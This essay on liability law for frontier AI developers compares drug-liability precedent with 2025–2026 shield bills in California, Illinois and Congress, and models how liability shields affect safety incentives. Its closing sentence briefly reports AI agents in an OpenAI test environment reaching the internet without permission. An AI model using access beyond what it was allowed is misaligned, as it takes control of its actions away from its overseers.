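*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Diana Levine, a musician who lost much of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which mentioned the danger but didn't forbid the method. The Supreme Court upheld her award against Wyeth, the drug's maker, because Congress had not expressly pre-empted suits over prescription drugs and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for permission. The Court added that lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards" and encourage manufacturers to disclose them. A lawsuit can reveal what a company knows and still make it reluctant to learn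 more, so this observation is consistent with Ramakrishnan's worry.

Even a demanding approval process can leave patients badly protected when a danger appears later. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling a wire that connected defibrillators to patients' hearts, because it could break. A federal judge dismissed the patients' suits in 2009 because the FDA had approved the wire. In 2010 Medtronic agreed to pay $268 million to settle the litigation, but the ruling had left the patients in a weak bargaining position.

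A frontier developer cannot claim the protection that Medtronic received. No American regulator approves a model's design, and a developer can strengthen its safeguards at any time, as Wyeth could with its warning.

### Bills to shield AI developers

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage. The bill failed in 2026.

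Illinois considered limiting AI developers' liability without requiring a certificate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

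The Illinois bill would have removed a developer's liability for ordinary carelessness only in the worst cases, such as mass-casualty disasters. A developer could still have owed damages for carelessly injuring one person. The FDA spent 20 hours reviewing the pacemaker in *Lohr*, and that review earned no immunity, while the Illinois bill would have granted immunity in exchange for documents that no official had to approve. On 22 May the state senate sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

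In July Illinois enacted a different law, closer to those of California and New York. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include skipping a required independent audit and not following the company's own safety framework. The duty to publish a framework doesn't begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. This differs from a liability shield because people who can't sue under the law may still be able to sue for negligence.

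Congress has considered both pre-emption and immunity. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. The ban exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so ordinary negligence suits would probably have continued. But a state could not have enforced a strict liability rule specific to AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July. In December 2025 President Trump told officials to draft a law overriding conflicting state AI laws, but only Congress can pass one.

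Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give developers a narrower immunity, protecting them from suits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and the main instructions governing its behaviour. The bill has not become law. Its approach has some logic because a doctor can check an AI's advice before acting on it, whereas nobody outside a developer can check an internal test in the same way.

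### The Treasury Secretary's refusal

On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged the House Financial Services Committee not to give AI companies "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). He said the companies were asking for an exemption in exchange for slowing down, and that making them liable for what they built was the best way to guarantee safety. On CNBC, he again rejected an exemption and said the companies could slow down "any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also said OpenAI's management was responsible for the July break-in.

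Bessent seems to have misdescribed at least one company's request. Days earlier, Amodei (2026) had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He added that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support. FedScoop quotes his request as a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes it as an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Such a waiver could let Anthropic and OpenAI discuss jointly delaying their models, but it would not stop Hugging Face from suing either of them. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill fits Bessent's description much better.

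Hanley and Rao also oppose the exemption, calling it "a ruse", though they suggest a structure for safety talks. Amodei's outline for federal legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists five principles, which include risk assessments and outside evaluators inside the companies but not a liability shield.

Bessent was right to reject a general shield from lawsuits. But the companies can slow down whenever they like, as he claims, only if each acts alone and accepts that it may lose customers to the others. If they agree to slow down together, they risk an antitrust suit. The threat of that suit could directly discourage a safety measure, and Congress could remove the threat without taking anything from people injured by a model.

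### What a shield buys

Supporters of a liability shield argue that developers will accept a demanding standard in return for protection. Kierans and colleagues would cap the liability of certified developers, and they cite the Price-Anderson Act as evidence that a cap can encourage companies to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily. The example is weak because American nuclear operators need a licence whether or not Congress limits their liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that a conditional shield would stop safety practice from improving, since a developer that met the standard would have less reason to exceed it.

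Both effects are possible. Suppose a developer causes $60 million of expected harm a year, and victims can prove half of it in court. Meeting a safety standard would cost $20 million and halve the harm, but it would save the developer only $15 million in damages, so the developer wouldn't do it. It would, however, buy a $4 million precaution that cuts the harm by a third, to $40 million. If meeting the standard shielded the developer from all liability, it would spend the $20 million but have no financial reason to buy the $4 million precaution as well. The table compares this with a weak standard, such as publishing a report, that costs $2 million and reduces the harm by a tenth.

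| | Expected harm a year | Damages paid | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Shield for the strong standard | $30 million | None | $30 million |
| Shield for the weak standard | $54 million | None | $54 million |

The strong standard makes people safer, but victims as a group are still worse off because they lose their compensation. A victims' fund could correct that. The weak standard is worse for the public in every way, but a developer lobbying for a liability shield would prefer it because it costs $18 million less.

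A legislature can make a standard less likely to become outdated by tying legal protection to its latest version. Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies a defence in data-breach suits if their security programmes follow a recognised framework. When the publisher revises the framework, a company has a year to meet the new version or it loses the defence. A year is a long time in frontier AI, but the same approach could work with a shorter deadline if somebody kept the standard up to date.

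A presumption of care would be safer than full immunity. Courts would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it met an independently checked standard, but a plaintiff could overcome that presumption by showing that the developer knew about a danger the standard had missed. If OpenAI had been protected this way for its test environment, a plaintiff could have challenged the presumption with what staff saw in late May, when agents were already reaching the internet without permission.
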